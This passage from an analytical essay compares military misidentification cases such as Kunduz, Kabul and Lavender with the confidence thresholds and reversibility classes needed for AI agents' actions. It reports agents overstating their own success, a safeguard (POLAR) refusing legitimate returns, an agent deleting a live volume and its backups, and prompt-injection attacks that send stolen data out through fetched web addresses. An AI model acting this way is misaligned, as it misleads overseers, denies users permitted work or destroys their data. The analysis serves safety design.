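Campbell concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. He did not call the attack a war crime, because nobody involved knew that the building was a hospital. According to CENTCOM (2016), the investigation identified 16 service members for possible discipline, and measures ranged from retraining to removal from command. The military also began loading the no-strike list into aircraft systems before take-off. This solves the crew's lack of access to the list, but not the failure at headquarters,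 where staff had the list and the coordinates and did not compare them. A computer could have compared them and held the attack until somebody resolved the match.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 26 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Commanders expected another attack. Three days later a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in the city, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

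Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike. Intelligence had warned of a white Corolla, and analysts followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. They saw it stop at a place they associated with Islamic State and saw men load containers into it. The analysts thought the containers held explosives, but they held water. The team told the officer with authority over the strike that it was "beyond reasonably certain" the car was the threat it had been tracking.

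Said attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and discount the rest. White Corollas are very common in Kabul, and aid workers load containers into cars. Each sighting fit an ordinary day's work about as well as it fit a planned bombing, so hours of surveillance added much less evidence than they seemed to. The video showed a child about two minutes before the missile launch, although Said thought a viewer could easily miss this in real time. He found no violation of the law of war. His suggestions included having someone argue against the identification before a strike.

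Rogers had less than four minutes to decide after learning of the threat, but the Kabul team had most of a day. The team believed an attack was imminent, so waiting seemed dangerous. Still, more time doesn't help much if analysts spend it fitting what they see to a single explanation.

### Expectation and false agreement

In all three cases, people formed a specific expectation before they had good evidence, then judged later information by how well it fitted. The Vincennes crew had some reason for its expectation. In the month before the shooting, US ships in the Gulf challenged 150 contacts by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the region every week. The crews had challenged only contacts that someone had already picked out as suspicious, so their experience was a poor guide to what was in the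 sky.

People can also drop the uncertainty from a judgement as they pass it on. In the U.S. Department of Defense investigators' timeline, the identification supervisor reported a "possible" F-14. Within about a minute, another operator had labelled the contact "F-14" on the large display, and an officer was reporting an inbound Iranian F-14 to Less. No new evidence justified dropping "possible". Psychologists who study intelligence analysts also report that people find it hard to reason with evidence that is only probably true, so they tend to accept or reject it whole and become overconfident.

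Agreement between several people then makes the belief look stronger than it is. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief that the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached it independently. If four observers are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are independent, all four will be wrong one time in 10,000, but if three of them repeat what the first said, all four will be wrong one time in ten. A commander who hears four matching reports can't tell which situation applies without asking where each report came from.

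Databases can fail in the same way. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, partly because none of the military and intelligence databases used to check the target had the embassy's correct location, so checking several of them gave no protection. AI agents face this problem whenever two systems copy their records from a common source. If a script mislabels a production volume "test" and another tool imports the label, an agent that checks both will find that they agree, but the second record adds no evidence that the label is correct.

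A search that finds nothing can mislead too. At Baghuz in Syria in 2019, a US commander approved a strike after partner forces said that no civilians were in the area, American troops reported seeing none, and drone video showed none. Estimates of the civilians killed range from four to 64. Seeing no civilians is good evidence that none are present only if the observers would probably have seen any who were there.

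### How often misidentification kills civilians

These cases became famous partly because the victims were clearly not combatants, so they are weak evidence of how common such errors are. Larry Lewis, who led several US military studies of civilian casualties, has attributed about half of those caused by American forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. The other main cause was collateral damage, in which forces hit the intended target and also killed bystanders. Lewis's access to classified incident files strengthens his estimate, but outsiders can't see those files to check how he and his colleagues categorized each case.

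In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), Azmat Khan of The New York Times examined more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The military found misidentification in only 4 per cent of cases, but at the places Khan and her colleagues visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured.

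Part of the gap between Lewis's half and Khan's third may be real. Lewis's figure covers soldiers on the ground, who often had to judge approaching strangers or cars, while Khan studied only air strikes. The gap between 4 and 17 per cent is probably due more to how people investigated. The military seldom visited the sites or interviewed survivors. An analyst who mistakes a family for fighters on video may make the same mistake when reviewing that video, and the error then never enters the count. Khan's sample is also biased, because reporters could reach only some places and did not choose them at random. The true share is uncertain, but 4 per cent is very likely too low.

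### Software that proposes targets

Some armed forces now use software to suggest whom or what to attack, leaving a person to approve the suggestion. The most detailed allegations concern Israel's war in Gaza. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had listed up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the report, the army had checked a sample by hand and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for a list of 37,000, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants.

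The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. It said its databases were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definition. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and no outside body has been able to test either account against the army's records.

If the officers' account is accurate, the content of the check is as troubling as its length. Confirming that a target is male would catch the system's mistakes about women, but it could not catch a civilian man wrongly marked as a fighter, even if the reviewer spent ten minutes on it.

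In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported another example from an Israeli intelligence officer. A spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals" listed at least 1,000 students due to take an exam. The officer said that it was the only incriminating evidence attached to several people's profiles, and that he had caught the mistake. He did so by opening the document rather than relying on its label. The Israeli military told the AP that analysts use AI to help identify targets but examine them independently with senior officers.

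Officials often answer worries about such systems by promising to keep a "human in the loop". Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that this phrase sets no threshold for how much the human must contribute, and that its meaning depends on which tasks the loop includes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only supervises it if the loop covers just speed and distance. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds and one who spends a day examining the evidence both count as humans in the loop.

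Weapons that select their own targets can also misidentify them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* defends the legality of these weapons and gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that may mistake heavy construction vehicles for armour. It argues that this flaw can make a particular use unlawful without making the weapon itself unlawful, because the danger depends on whether such vehicles are likely to be nearby. The same reasoning suggests that an AI agent's past accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy in a new setting. An agent that never confuses staging with production at a company that names them clearly may often confuse them at a company with unclear names.

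The worst known targeting error of 2026 seems to have come from old data. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. Officers had reportedly set the coordinates using outdated intelligence that still listed the building as part of a neighbouring naval base, although the two had been separated years before. Anyone working from that record could have made the same mistake, with or without the targeting software that many people suspected.

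### The standard or its application

Kunduz is the easiest case to blame on how people applied the standard, because Campbell found that they had broken the rules. If anyone had checked the no-strike list, the crew would not have had the reasonable certainty required to fire.

The Kabul strike is a harder case because the strike team said it had exceeded the standard, and Said found no breach of the law. Requiring reasonable certainty did not prevent the strike because the team already felt reasonably certain. With a stricter phrase such as "near certainty", somebody might have looked again, but the same analysts might equally have described the same belief in stronger words. The Vincennes case is better evidence about the self-defence rule than about positive identification.

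The law of war judges a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* traces this standard, the Rendulic Rule, to a trial after the Second World War. The rule is a fair way to decide whether to punish somebody, but it is less useful for judging whether a procedure works, since a procedure can regularly give honest people bad information without anyone being at fault. Crowe argued, correctly, that Rogers could not have double-checked every report in the heat of battle, but Rogers's air adviser needed only to glance at his screen.

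The standard's main weakness is that it requires a level of confidence but does not specify what evidence must support it. A rule could have required the adviser to read the altitude from the instrument, or headquarters to compare the coordinates with the no-strike list, and neither check depends on how sure anyone feels. Such rules have limits, because no list would have shown the Kabul team that Ahmadi was an aid worker, and a search of old records would have reinforced the error at Minab. Nobody can calculate the standard's failure rate from these investigations, because armed forces publish no comparable record of cases in which a soldier or pilot was unsure, held fire and turned out to be right.

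## How much certainty an action needs

The words "reasonable certainty" do not tell a commander how certain to be, and Schmitt and Schauss doubt that any single figure could. They offer an inequality instead. The identification of a target is good enough for an attack when:

*value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it*

In their example, an attacker hopes to disrupt an insurgent group by killing its commander, who is in a certain building according to intelligence. The probability of achieving this effect combines the chance that the attacker has the right target, the chance that the attack will kill him, and how far his death would disrupt a group that may have a replacement ready. The probability of harm combines the chance that the target is actually a protected person or object with the chance that the attack will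 kill or damage it. Doubt about identity therefore makes success less likely and harm more likely. Harm to bystanders falls under a separate rule of proportionality and is not counted here.

Schmitt and Schauss intend the formula to show a commander which considerations conflict, and they warn several times against using it as a calculator. They write that reducing targeting to mechanical sums "would badly distort our intent", because nobody can put an exact value on the effect of an attack or calculate exactly how likely that effect is.

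In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Vestner (2024) argues that a military using AI to find targets will have to define "doubt" as a number, because the system needs a parameter. He gives 80 per cent certainty as an example and says the figure could vary with the situation but could never fall below 50 per cent.

### From the inequality to a threshold

Numbers are less artificial for many AI agents, because a wrong refund or a lost database has a cost that somebody can estimate in money. The inequality also becomes much simpler under a few assumptions. The action does what it is meant to do, as a delete command normally does. Acting on the right target gains a benefit *B*, acting on the wrong one causes a harm *H* and gains nothing, and doing nothing costs nothing. *B* and *H* are in the same units, and *p* is the true probability that the target is right. The agent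 should then act only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If a wrong deletion would cost nine times what a right one would gain, the agent must be more than 90 per cent sure.

Research on medical decisions has long included the same rule, although doctors have not widely used it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version, which is to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). This is the same fraction written differently. In 1999, Eric Horvitz applied the rule to a software agent in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His LookOut system read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and compared the expected value of opening the calendar with that of doing nothing. When the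 probability was intermediate, it asked the user.

Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the rule fails if the values already include the probability. An operator could easily make this mistake with an agent. *H* is the loss when the target is wrong. If the operator instead enters the average loss per deletion, including the thousands that went well, they count the rarity of errors twice and get a threshold that is far too low.

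Under this formula, Vestner's fixed threshold of 80 per cent is right only when a mistake does four times as much harm as a success does good. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly notes that, for assistants that offer help unasked, a fixed cut-off on the probability that the user needs help may not be the best rule if the actions differ in other ways.

At the other extreme, if the benefit is four times the harm, the formula permits an action that is 80 per cent likely to hit the wrong target. Haque's minimum of reasonable belief exists to prevent that result in decisions to kill. Agents need some protection against it too, because the person who gains from an action is often not the person a mistake would harm. A hosting company that counted only its own losses could set a low *H* for a customer's bookings. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026)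 notes that the loss function encodes "whose costs count and how much", and recommends that anyone who sets it by hand document it and have it audited.

### When the agent can check first

So far the agent could only act or do nothing, but most agents can also gather more information first. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) analyzes the equivalent choice for a doctor who can order a test. If disease is very unlikely, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and if it is very likely, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only when the probability of disease falls between those two thresholds.

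Suppose an agent can make a check that costs *c* and always gives the right answer, and that acting on the wrong target loses *L*. If the agent acts at once, its expected loss from error is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it checks, it pays *c* and avoids the error. Checking is therefore better whenever *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, or:

*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

If deleting the wrong volume would destroy $10,000 worth of data and a lookup costs $2 in computing and delay, the agent should skip the lookup only when the probability that it has the right volume is above 1 − 2/10,000, or 0.9998. That means it would be wrong less than once in 5,000 such cases.

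If the agent couldn't check, the certainty it needed would depend on the value of the deletion. If clearing the volume saves 100 dollars in storage fees, the earlier formula gives a threshold of about 0.99. When the agent can check, this benefit doesn't affect the upper threshold, because an agent that checks and finds it was right still gets the 100 dollars. The benefit affects only whether checking is worthwhile, which it is here if the agent is more than 2 per cent sure that the deletion is right. Schmitt and Schauss accept more doubt when a battlefield target is more valuable, but the importance of an agent's task doesn't justify skipping a cheap and reliable check.

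| Loss from a wrong act | Threshold with a 2-dollar lookup | Threshold with a 20-dollar check by a person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 dollars | 0.9998 | 0.998 |
| 1,000,000 dollars | 0.999998 | 0.99998 |

The same belief can therefore be certain enough for one action and not for another. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that stored a delivery address sixty days ago and recorded a confidence of 0.72 in it. The agent can send routine printed documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before it ships something valuable. If a check cost 2 dollars and always caught a wrong address, it would be worth making when a wrong delivery would lose more than about 7 dollars. Asking the user is also a check, and in *Value of Information* (2026) an agent asks only when it expects the answer to improve its decision enough to outweigh the burden of asking.

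Safeguards lower the threshold by reducing *L*. If a backup recovers 99 per cent of the loss, a wrong deletion costs 100 dollars instead of 10,000, and the threshold falls from 0.9998 to 0.98. The agent may then skip the lookup if it would be wrong less than once in 50 cases. Because the backup lowers the threshold this much, the operator needs to be sure that it works and would survive the deletion. At PocketOS, the call that deleted the volume also deleted the customer's backups.

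How a safeguard fails also matters. A backup that always restores 99 per cent of the data leaves the same average loss as one that restores everything 99 times in 100, but when the second fails, the loss is the full 10,000 dollars. A small firm that could not survive that loss should set a higher threshold than one based on the average alone.

When the user can easily correct a mistake, acting may be a convenient way to find out what the user wanted. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking first with that of acting and learning from the correction. After an irreversible action, any correction comes too late for the agent to use, so acting can't replace asking.

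The law of war has a version of the check-first rule that favours checking. According to Schmitt and Schauss, attackers who are certain enough to attack must still use any feasible means to resolve remaining doubt, unless that doubt is only speculation. They consider any precaution feasible unless its military disadvantage is excessive in relation to the civilian harm at risk. By that standard, a $2 lookup would almost always be feasible.

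### Unreliable checks, delay and repeated acts

Real checks make mistakes, and this affects whether an agent should check at all, as well as how certain it must be before acting. Wang and colleagues prove that, with an imperfect check, the best choice can pass through three stages as an error becomes more harmful. The agent should act without checking at low stakes, check at higher stakes, and decline without checking at the highest, because even a favourable result would leave too much risk.

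Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure of its target, a check costs 2 dollars and is right 95 per cent of the time whether or not the target is correct, and declining the task costs 20 dollars in annoyance and lost work. By their formula, the agent should act at once if a mistake would cost less than about 51 dollars, check if it would cost between 51 and about 3,040 dollars, and decline above that. For the 10,000-dollar deletion, a favourable check would raise the agent's confidence to 99.4 per cent, but the expected loss from acting would still be 58 dollars, more than the cost of declining. The agent would decline whatever the check showed, so it should not pay for one.

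A second check may make the task worth attempting. If its errors are independent of the first check's, two favourable answers cut the expected loss from acting to about 3 dollars. Planning for both checks then costs about 10 dollars on average, including the cases where the agent ends up declining, compared with 20 dollars for declining at once. An agent that considers only one check at a time would miss this. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone tools. In one configuration, their system carried out only 17 per cent of the safe actions when it looked one check ahead, but all of them when it looked two ahead. The calculation no longer holds if the second check uses a copy of the first one's data, as happened with the databases that all gave the wrong location for the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

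Another experiment tested whether an agent that considers the stakes behaves differently from one that considers only how reliable its information seems. Only the size of the loss varied, while the action and the evidence stayed the same. The agent that considered the stakes checked none of the low-loss cases, 16 per cent of the medium-loss cases and 63 per cent of the high-loss cases, and it never took a harmful action in the high-loss group. When the loss was left out of its reasoning, it took a harmful action in 64 per cent of the high-loss cases.

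Delay adds to the cost of a check. If an agent is trying to shut out an intruder and waiting for an answer would cost another 500 dollars, the certainty needed to risk the 10,000-dollar mistake falls from 0.9998 to about 0.95. The soldier's claim to act on less certainty is legitimate to the extent that waiting has a real cost, and an operator should have to say what that cost is.

An agent that sends 10,000 payments of one dollar each should not spend 2 dollars checking each one, because the check costs more than the payment. But if it chose all the recipients with one rule, an error in that rule could misdirect all 10,000 dollars. A single 2-dollar check of the rule would protect the whole sum, and the threshold is again 0.9998. The threshold should therefore apply to everything one mistake could affect, which may be a batch of actions. An agent should not be able to avoid the threshold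 by splitting a large action into small ones.

Even independent errors accumulate. An agent that takes 5,000 actions, each with a 0.9998 chance of being right, has about a 63 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. That risk may be acceptable if a mistake costs 10,000 dollars, because the expected loss only equals what the checks would have cost. But if one mistake would close the business, the real loss is much more than 10,000 dollars, so the risk is unacceptable and the threshold should be higher to begin with.

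### Why the highest thresholds need evidence

All of this assumes that somebody knows *p*. The main objection to a threshold of 0.9998 is that nobody can verify that a model's confidence is accurate at that level. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent is wrong less than once in 5,000 cases, a tester would need about 15,000 independent cases with no errors. The tester would have to know the right answer in each case, and might have to repeat the test for a new model or a customer who names things differently.

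Current measurements are nowhere near that precise. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents built on three models to estimate the probability that they had completed programming tasks. Their average estimates ranged from 61 to 77 per cent, but their actual success rates were between 22 and 35 per cent. The agent with the lowest success rate gave estimates averaging 99 per cent before starting work, enough to pass a threshold of 0.98. These results show that an agent can report near-certainty when it is usually wrong. They are weak evidence of how often an agent picks the wrong target, because the tasks were hard for these models, newer models have since overtaken them, and judging a whole program is harder than naming a storage volume.

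Training and statistical correction make a model's confidence more accurate, but not accurate enough for irreversible actions. Hathidara (2026, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*) trained a small agent on simulated household tasks and cut the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12. Wang and colleagues reduced a similar gap from 0.32 to 0.08 by correcting a model's raw confidence with data on past errors. Even a gap of 0.08 is 400 times the difference between 0.9998 and certainty.

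A clean test record can mislead as well. On ToolSandbox, Wang and colleagues' system approved no harmful action in 1,800 evaluations (600 cases, each run three times). Even if all 1,800 had been independent, this would only show an error rate below about one in 600. When they moved the core of the system to AppWorld, another simulated environment, and adjusted it with AppWorld data, 8 per cent of the evaluated cases ended in a harmful action that it had approved.

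Where nobody can test a numerical level of certainty, the best reply is to specify the evidence an agent needs instead. For example, before deleting a live storage volume, an agent might need a user instruction that names the volume and a record, fetched within the last few minutes, of which environment uses it. The PocketOS agent would have failed this requirement however confident it was. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also defines when an agent may act by what the agent has seen, asked the user or disclosed in time, rather than by a probability.

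An organisation can still use the arithmetic to decide which actions justify a demanding check and to estimate where to switch from confidence to evidence. Testing a threshold of 0.9 takes about 30 independent cases without an error, and testing 0.98 takes about 150, which many organisations could manage for a common type of action. Somewhere above 0.98, testing becomes impractical and the organisation should apply the evidence requirement instead. Corn's tiers also require more as the consequences of error grow, but most of their requirements are degrees of proof, which an agent could claim to have met without looking at anything.

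Required evidence can also be wrong. The record at Minab still listed a school as part of a naval base, so a rule requiring that record would have allowed the strike. But an organisation can sample its own register of storage volumes, count the wrong entries and correct them. The error count and the corrections then apply to every agent that uses the register, whichever model it runs on. For the same reason, the agent has to supply the record itself rather than a statement that it has checked, which would only be another report of its confidence.

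## Sorting agent actions by whether they can be undone

An organisation that sets thresholds by how much harm a mistake would do has to estimate that harm for every tool call. Somebody can do this for one storage volume, but nobody will do it for each of the hundreds of calls an agent may make in an afternoon. It is easier to sort actions into a few classes by whether anyone can undo them. A recoverable mistake does less harm and so justifies a lower threshold, which leaves the demanding checks for everything else.

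Irreversible actions may be a small share of what agents do. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude judged each call in isolation, some of the calls may have been simulations, and nearly half came from software engineering, where version control makes a lot of work easy to reverse. But if it is even approximately right, a rule requiring the same check before every call would mean that nearly all the checks were on actions somebody could undo.

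Whether an action can be undone doesn't determine how much harm it does. A company can refund a wrong charge to a customer's card, but by then the customer's rent payment may have bounced. Classifying actions by reversibility therefore can't replace estimating their harm where the stakes are high.

### Five classes

In November, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposed five classes of action and applied them to tools that agents already use. The examples below come from the paper's tests on git and on SQLite, a small database program.

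| Class | What recovery involves | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Displaying the code changes selected for the next commit | Act |
| R1, restorable | The actor can restore the exact earlier state | Committing those changes, which saves them as a new version | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
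| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clearing the selection of changes for the next commit | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Running a command that rewrites database records | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Testing the undo explains the less obvious placements. Creating a table is in R2 because deleting the table can leave a trivial difference from the earlier state. If the table numbers its rows automatically, SQLite also creates an internal table to keep count, and that one remains, empty, after the deletion. Clearing git's selection is in R3 because a developer may have selected only some of the changes in a file, and adding the file again selects all of them instead of restoring that choice. The command that rewrites records is in R4 because the tool makes the change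 permanent before it returns, so a later rollback command cannot cancel it.

R3 also covers all changes to access rights, credentials, availability and physical objects. An agent usually can't repair an R3 mistake by itself, so much of R3 is irreversible from the agent's point of view, even though someone else could repair the damage.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration, the requirement for R1:

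- somebody recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or a copy made before the action;
- the actor can already write that state back without another person's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. It may record a product's old price even though the agent has no permission to change prices back, or customers have already bought at the wrong price.

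Because of the second condition, the class depends on who is acting. When someone deletes a storage volume on Railway, the company emails a restoration link to the workspace's administrators, according to *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a thread on its help forum. For an administrator, the deletion is restorable while the link works. An agent that can't open that email needs a person to restore the volume, so for that agent the same deletion is R3.

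### One tool in several classes

The class of a tool call depends on its arguments as well as the tool. A file-editing tool changes nothing if the agent asks only for a preview, but overwrites the file if given a different argument. Waghmare and Sufi give each tool the class of its broadest effect, then write rules that lower the class for particular forms of call. If an argument is missing or fits none of the rules, the call keeps the higher class.

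The lowering rules have to describe a form of call that is known to be safe, not just check that dangerous words are absent. A database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes something, so the rules can't treat every SELECT command as safe. The software assigned the expected class in all 738 checks of these rules, but this shows only that it follows the rules, because the expected answers came from the rules themselves.

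A tool that nobody has classified counts as R4. This default will sometimes interrupt a person over a harmless call, but the opposite default would let an agent do permanent damage with any unlabelled tool. It would also reward people for leaving tools unlabelled. An operator can lower the class by recording a reason, unless the action discloses information.

An action's class sometimes depends on facts that aren't in the call. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it with the browser's own restore command. This restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and it didn't restore text in a rich editor in any of the three. The registry has a single label for closing a tab, R3, which can't reflect these differences. A careful operator would test the undo in the setting where the agent will work.

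### Whether the labels are right

Many tools already carry another kind of label, defined by the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools through programs called servers. A server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with the outside world. If it omits a mark, the default is the riskier setting. But Model Context Protocol (2026) calls these marks hints, since a tool marked read-only can still delete files. Software is supposed to rely on them only when they come from a trusted server.

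Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They classified 333 of the tools as R0 and 115 of the remaining 203 as R4. They could compare their label with the one implied by the hints for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118. The hints cannot express compensation, so every comparable R2 tool was a mismatch.

If a person must approve everything from R2 upwards, the hints and the registry lead to different outcomes for 61 tools. Of these, 41 would need approval only under the hints and 20 only under the registry. The hints label ten of those 20 as read-only, while the registry labels them as irreversible.

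None of this shows which label is correct. AI helped draft the registry, and the only human review is weak evidence. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, but an AI had proposed 139 of those ratings, and he approved them in batches. Even so, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, and most of the rest were stricter.

The overall figure of about half slightly understates how well the registry's labels matched the reviewer's, because the sample included every tool from the two rarest classes, R1 and R2. Weighted by how common each class is, the match would be about 74 per cent. The pattern of disagreement is more worrying than the total. The reviewer mostly kept the labels at the two extremes, but he moved 30 of the 31 tools marked R1 to a higher class. R1 is the class in which an agent may change something without asking, so the permission to act alone depends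 on the labels he disagreed with most often.

### What the classes cost in interruptions

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether a graded scheme would interrupt people less than a blanket rule. They took 2,158 recorded runs of agents doing office and customer-service tasks, all using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted the calls at which each policy would have stopped for approval. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, where nobody was attacking the agent, the graded scheme would have required 1,904 approvals, slightly more than the 1,895 required by a simple rule of asking before every write. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt.

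So the grading saved people no questions, probably because it can do so only when a write is fully restorable, and these tasks contained few such writes. Airline bookings and shop orders are also very different from the mostly technical traffic behind Anthropic's 0.8 per cent figure. The result is less discouraging if the class is used to decide which calls need an automatic lookup, since a lookup is much less of a burden than asking a person.

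Waghmare and Sufi's policy did better against attacks, but its advantage over asking before every write came from a feature separate from the classes. In the other 949 runs, material the agent would read contained planted hostile instructions. Waghmare and Sufi could trace a successful attack to a particular action in 29 of these runs. Their policy would have paused that action in all 29, while asking before every write would have paused it in 18. The other 11 would have been paused because, once an agent has read any data, the software treats every call that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes fetching a web page, because the requested address can carry stolen text. When they counted web visits as ordinary reading, the advantage disappeared.

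### When the undo destroys someone's work

Suppose an agent makes a bad edit to a shared file, and a colleague improves another paragraph before anyone notices the mistake. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the copy saved before the agent started removed both the agent's edit and the colleague's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

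The database version of this mistake is harder to spot. An agent accidentally creates a table, a user adds a row to it, and the agent deletes the table to clean up. The user's row is lost, but the database matches its original state, so an automatic before-and-after comparison would show a perfect recovery.

A third variant occurred with Git. The usual way to undo a commit is to step the branch back by one. If a colleague has committed something since the agent did, that command removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place. This is a wrong-target error, because "the latest commit" no longer refers to the agent's commit. In these tests, a guard that blocked the undo if anything had changed protected the later work.

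Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe for failures, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often recovery fails in practice. They do show that an R1 label should include a condition about later changes, and that the existence of an undo command does not supply one.

### Working out the undo before acting

Classifying an action as reversible assumes that it can be undone whenever it is taken. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks this before each call. A person first records how every tool in a domain can be reversed: exactly by another tool, only under some condition, with some loss, or not at all. When the agent proposes a call, the software uses these entries and the current state of the database to search for a sequence of steps that would reverse it.

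Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores *w*, the weight the person gave the entry. A compensating step scores *w* × (1 − loss), so a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 give 0.855. Steps that use something up for good or send something outside score zero. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. Exact reversals are rare. After cancelling an airline reservation, for example, the agent can book the same seat again, but the passenger gets a new reservation number and perhaps a new price.

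Scoring a plan by its weakest step means that one irreversible step is enough to block it, which is sensible. But ten steps that each cause a moderate loss score the same as one. POLAR adds up the losses, but uses the total only to choose between plans that have already passed.

Kang and colleagues tested six small and mid-sized models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is complete success, but scores fell for the stronger models and on most retail tasks. It is also unclear whether searching for a way to undo actions produced the gains, because a stripped-down version that refused nearly every change to an airline booking improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same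 tests.

The retail results suggest that POLAR misuses its score. With one model, POLAR blocked 150 attempts to return delivered goods because a return has effects outside the shop's system. But a customer who asks to return a jacket presumably wants the return to happen. The score measures how hard a mistake would be to repair, so 0.80 doesn't mean an 80% chance that the agent has the right order. When the score is low, it makes sense to check the order number and the customer's request, but the score is a poor reason to refuse a request that passes both checks.

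POLAR also never tests the undo sequence it finds. If the person who wrote the entries forgot to record that a tool notifies a supplier, POLAR will find a sequence that leaves the supplier misinformed.

### Copies, delays and compensating actions

An operator can move an action into a milder class by changing the conditions around it, most simply by saving a copy first. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the software must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts. If copying fails, the action returns to its stricter class. A copy can restore only what it contains, so saving a file does not reverse a payment that the edited file triggers.

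Restoring a backup can be destructive too. When a customer restores one, Railway keeps the replaced volume, so the current data survive. But it removes every backup newer than the one restored, so an agent that picks too old a backup could lose the one it should have used. Railway also offers recovery to any moment within an archive period, which helps when the mistake happened between two backups.

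Delayed deletion, often called soft delete, takes data out of use immediately but keeps it for a fixed time. Google Cloud keeps deleted files for seven days by default, and nobody can permanently delete them during that time. This restriction is useful with agents, since an agent told to free up space might otherwise permanently delete the retained files too.

The protection has to cover every route to the same action. Railway's 48-hour delay did not cover the command that deleted PocketOS's data. A different customer had lost a volume through the same gap eleven days earlier, according to *Postgress volume lost*, another thread on the company's forum. A delay also helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. If an agent deletes the wrong volume on a Friday evening, the 48 hours run out before anyone is back at work.

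When nobody can restore the earlier state, the remaining option is to compensate for the change. The standard method is the saga, which database researchers worked out in 1987. It splits a long job into steps and gives each step an action that makes up for it. If the job fails, those actions run in reverse order. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the booking falls through, the agent can release the flight for a refund and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot recall the email.

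A compensating action is a new action that needs its own permissions and can itself fail, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. The hotel may refuse the cancellation, or the agent may have permission to book but not to cancel. SagaLLM, an earlier system, leaves the choice of compensating action to a language model, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that the model may invent one. An agent that has just acted on the wrong record may also choose the wrong remedy. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

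### Disclosure

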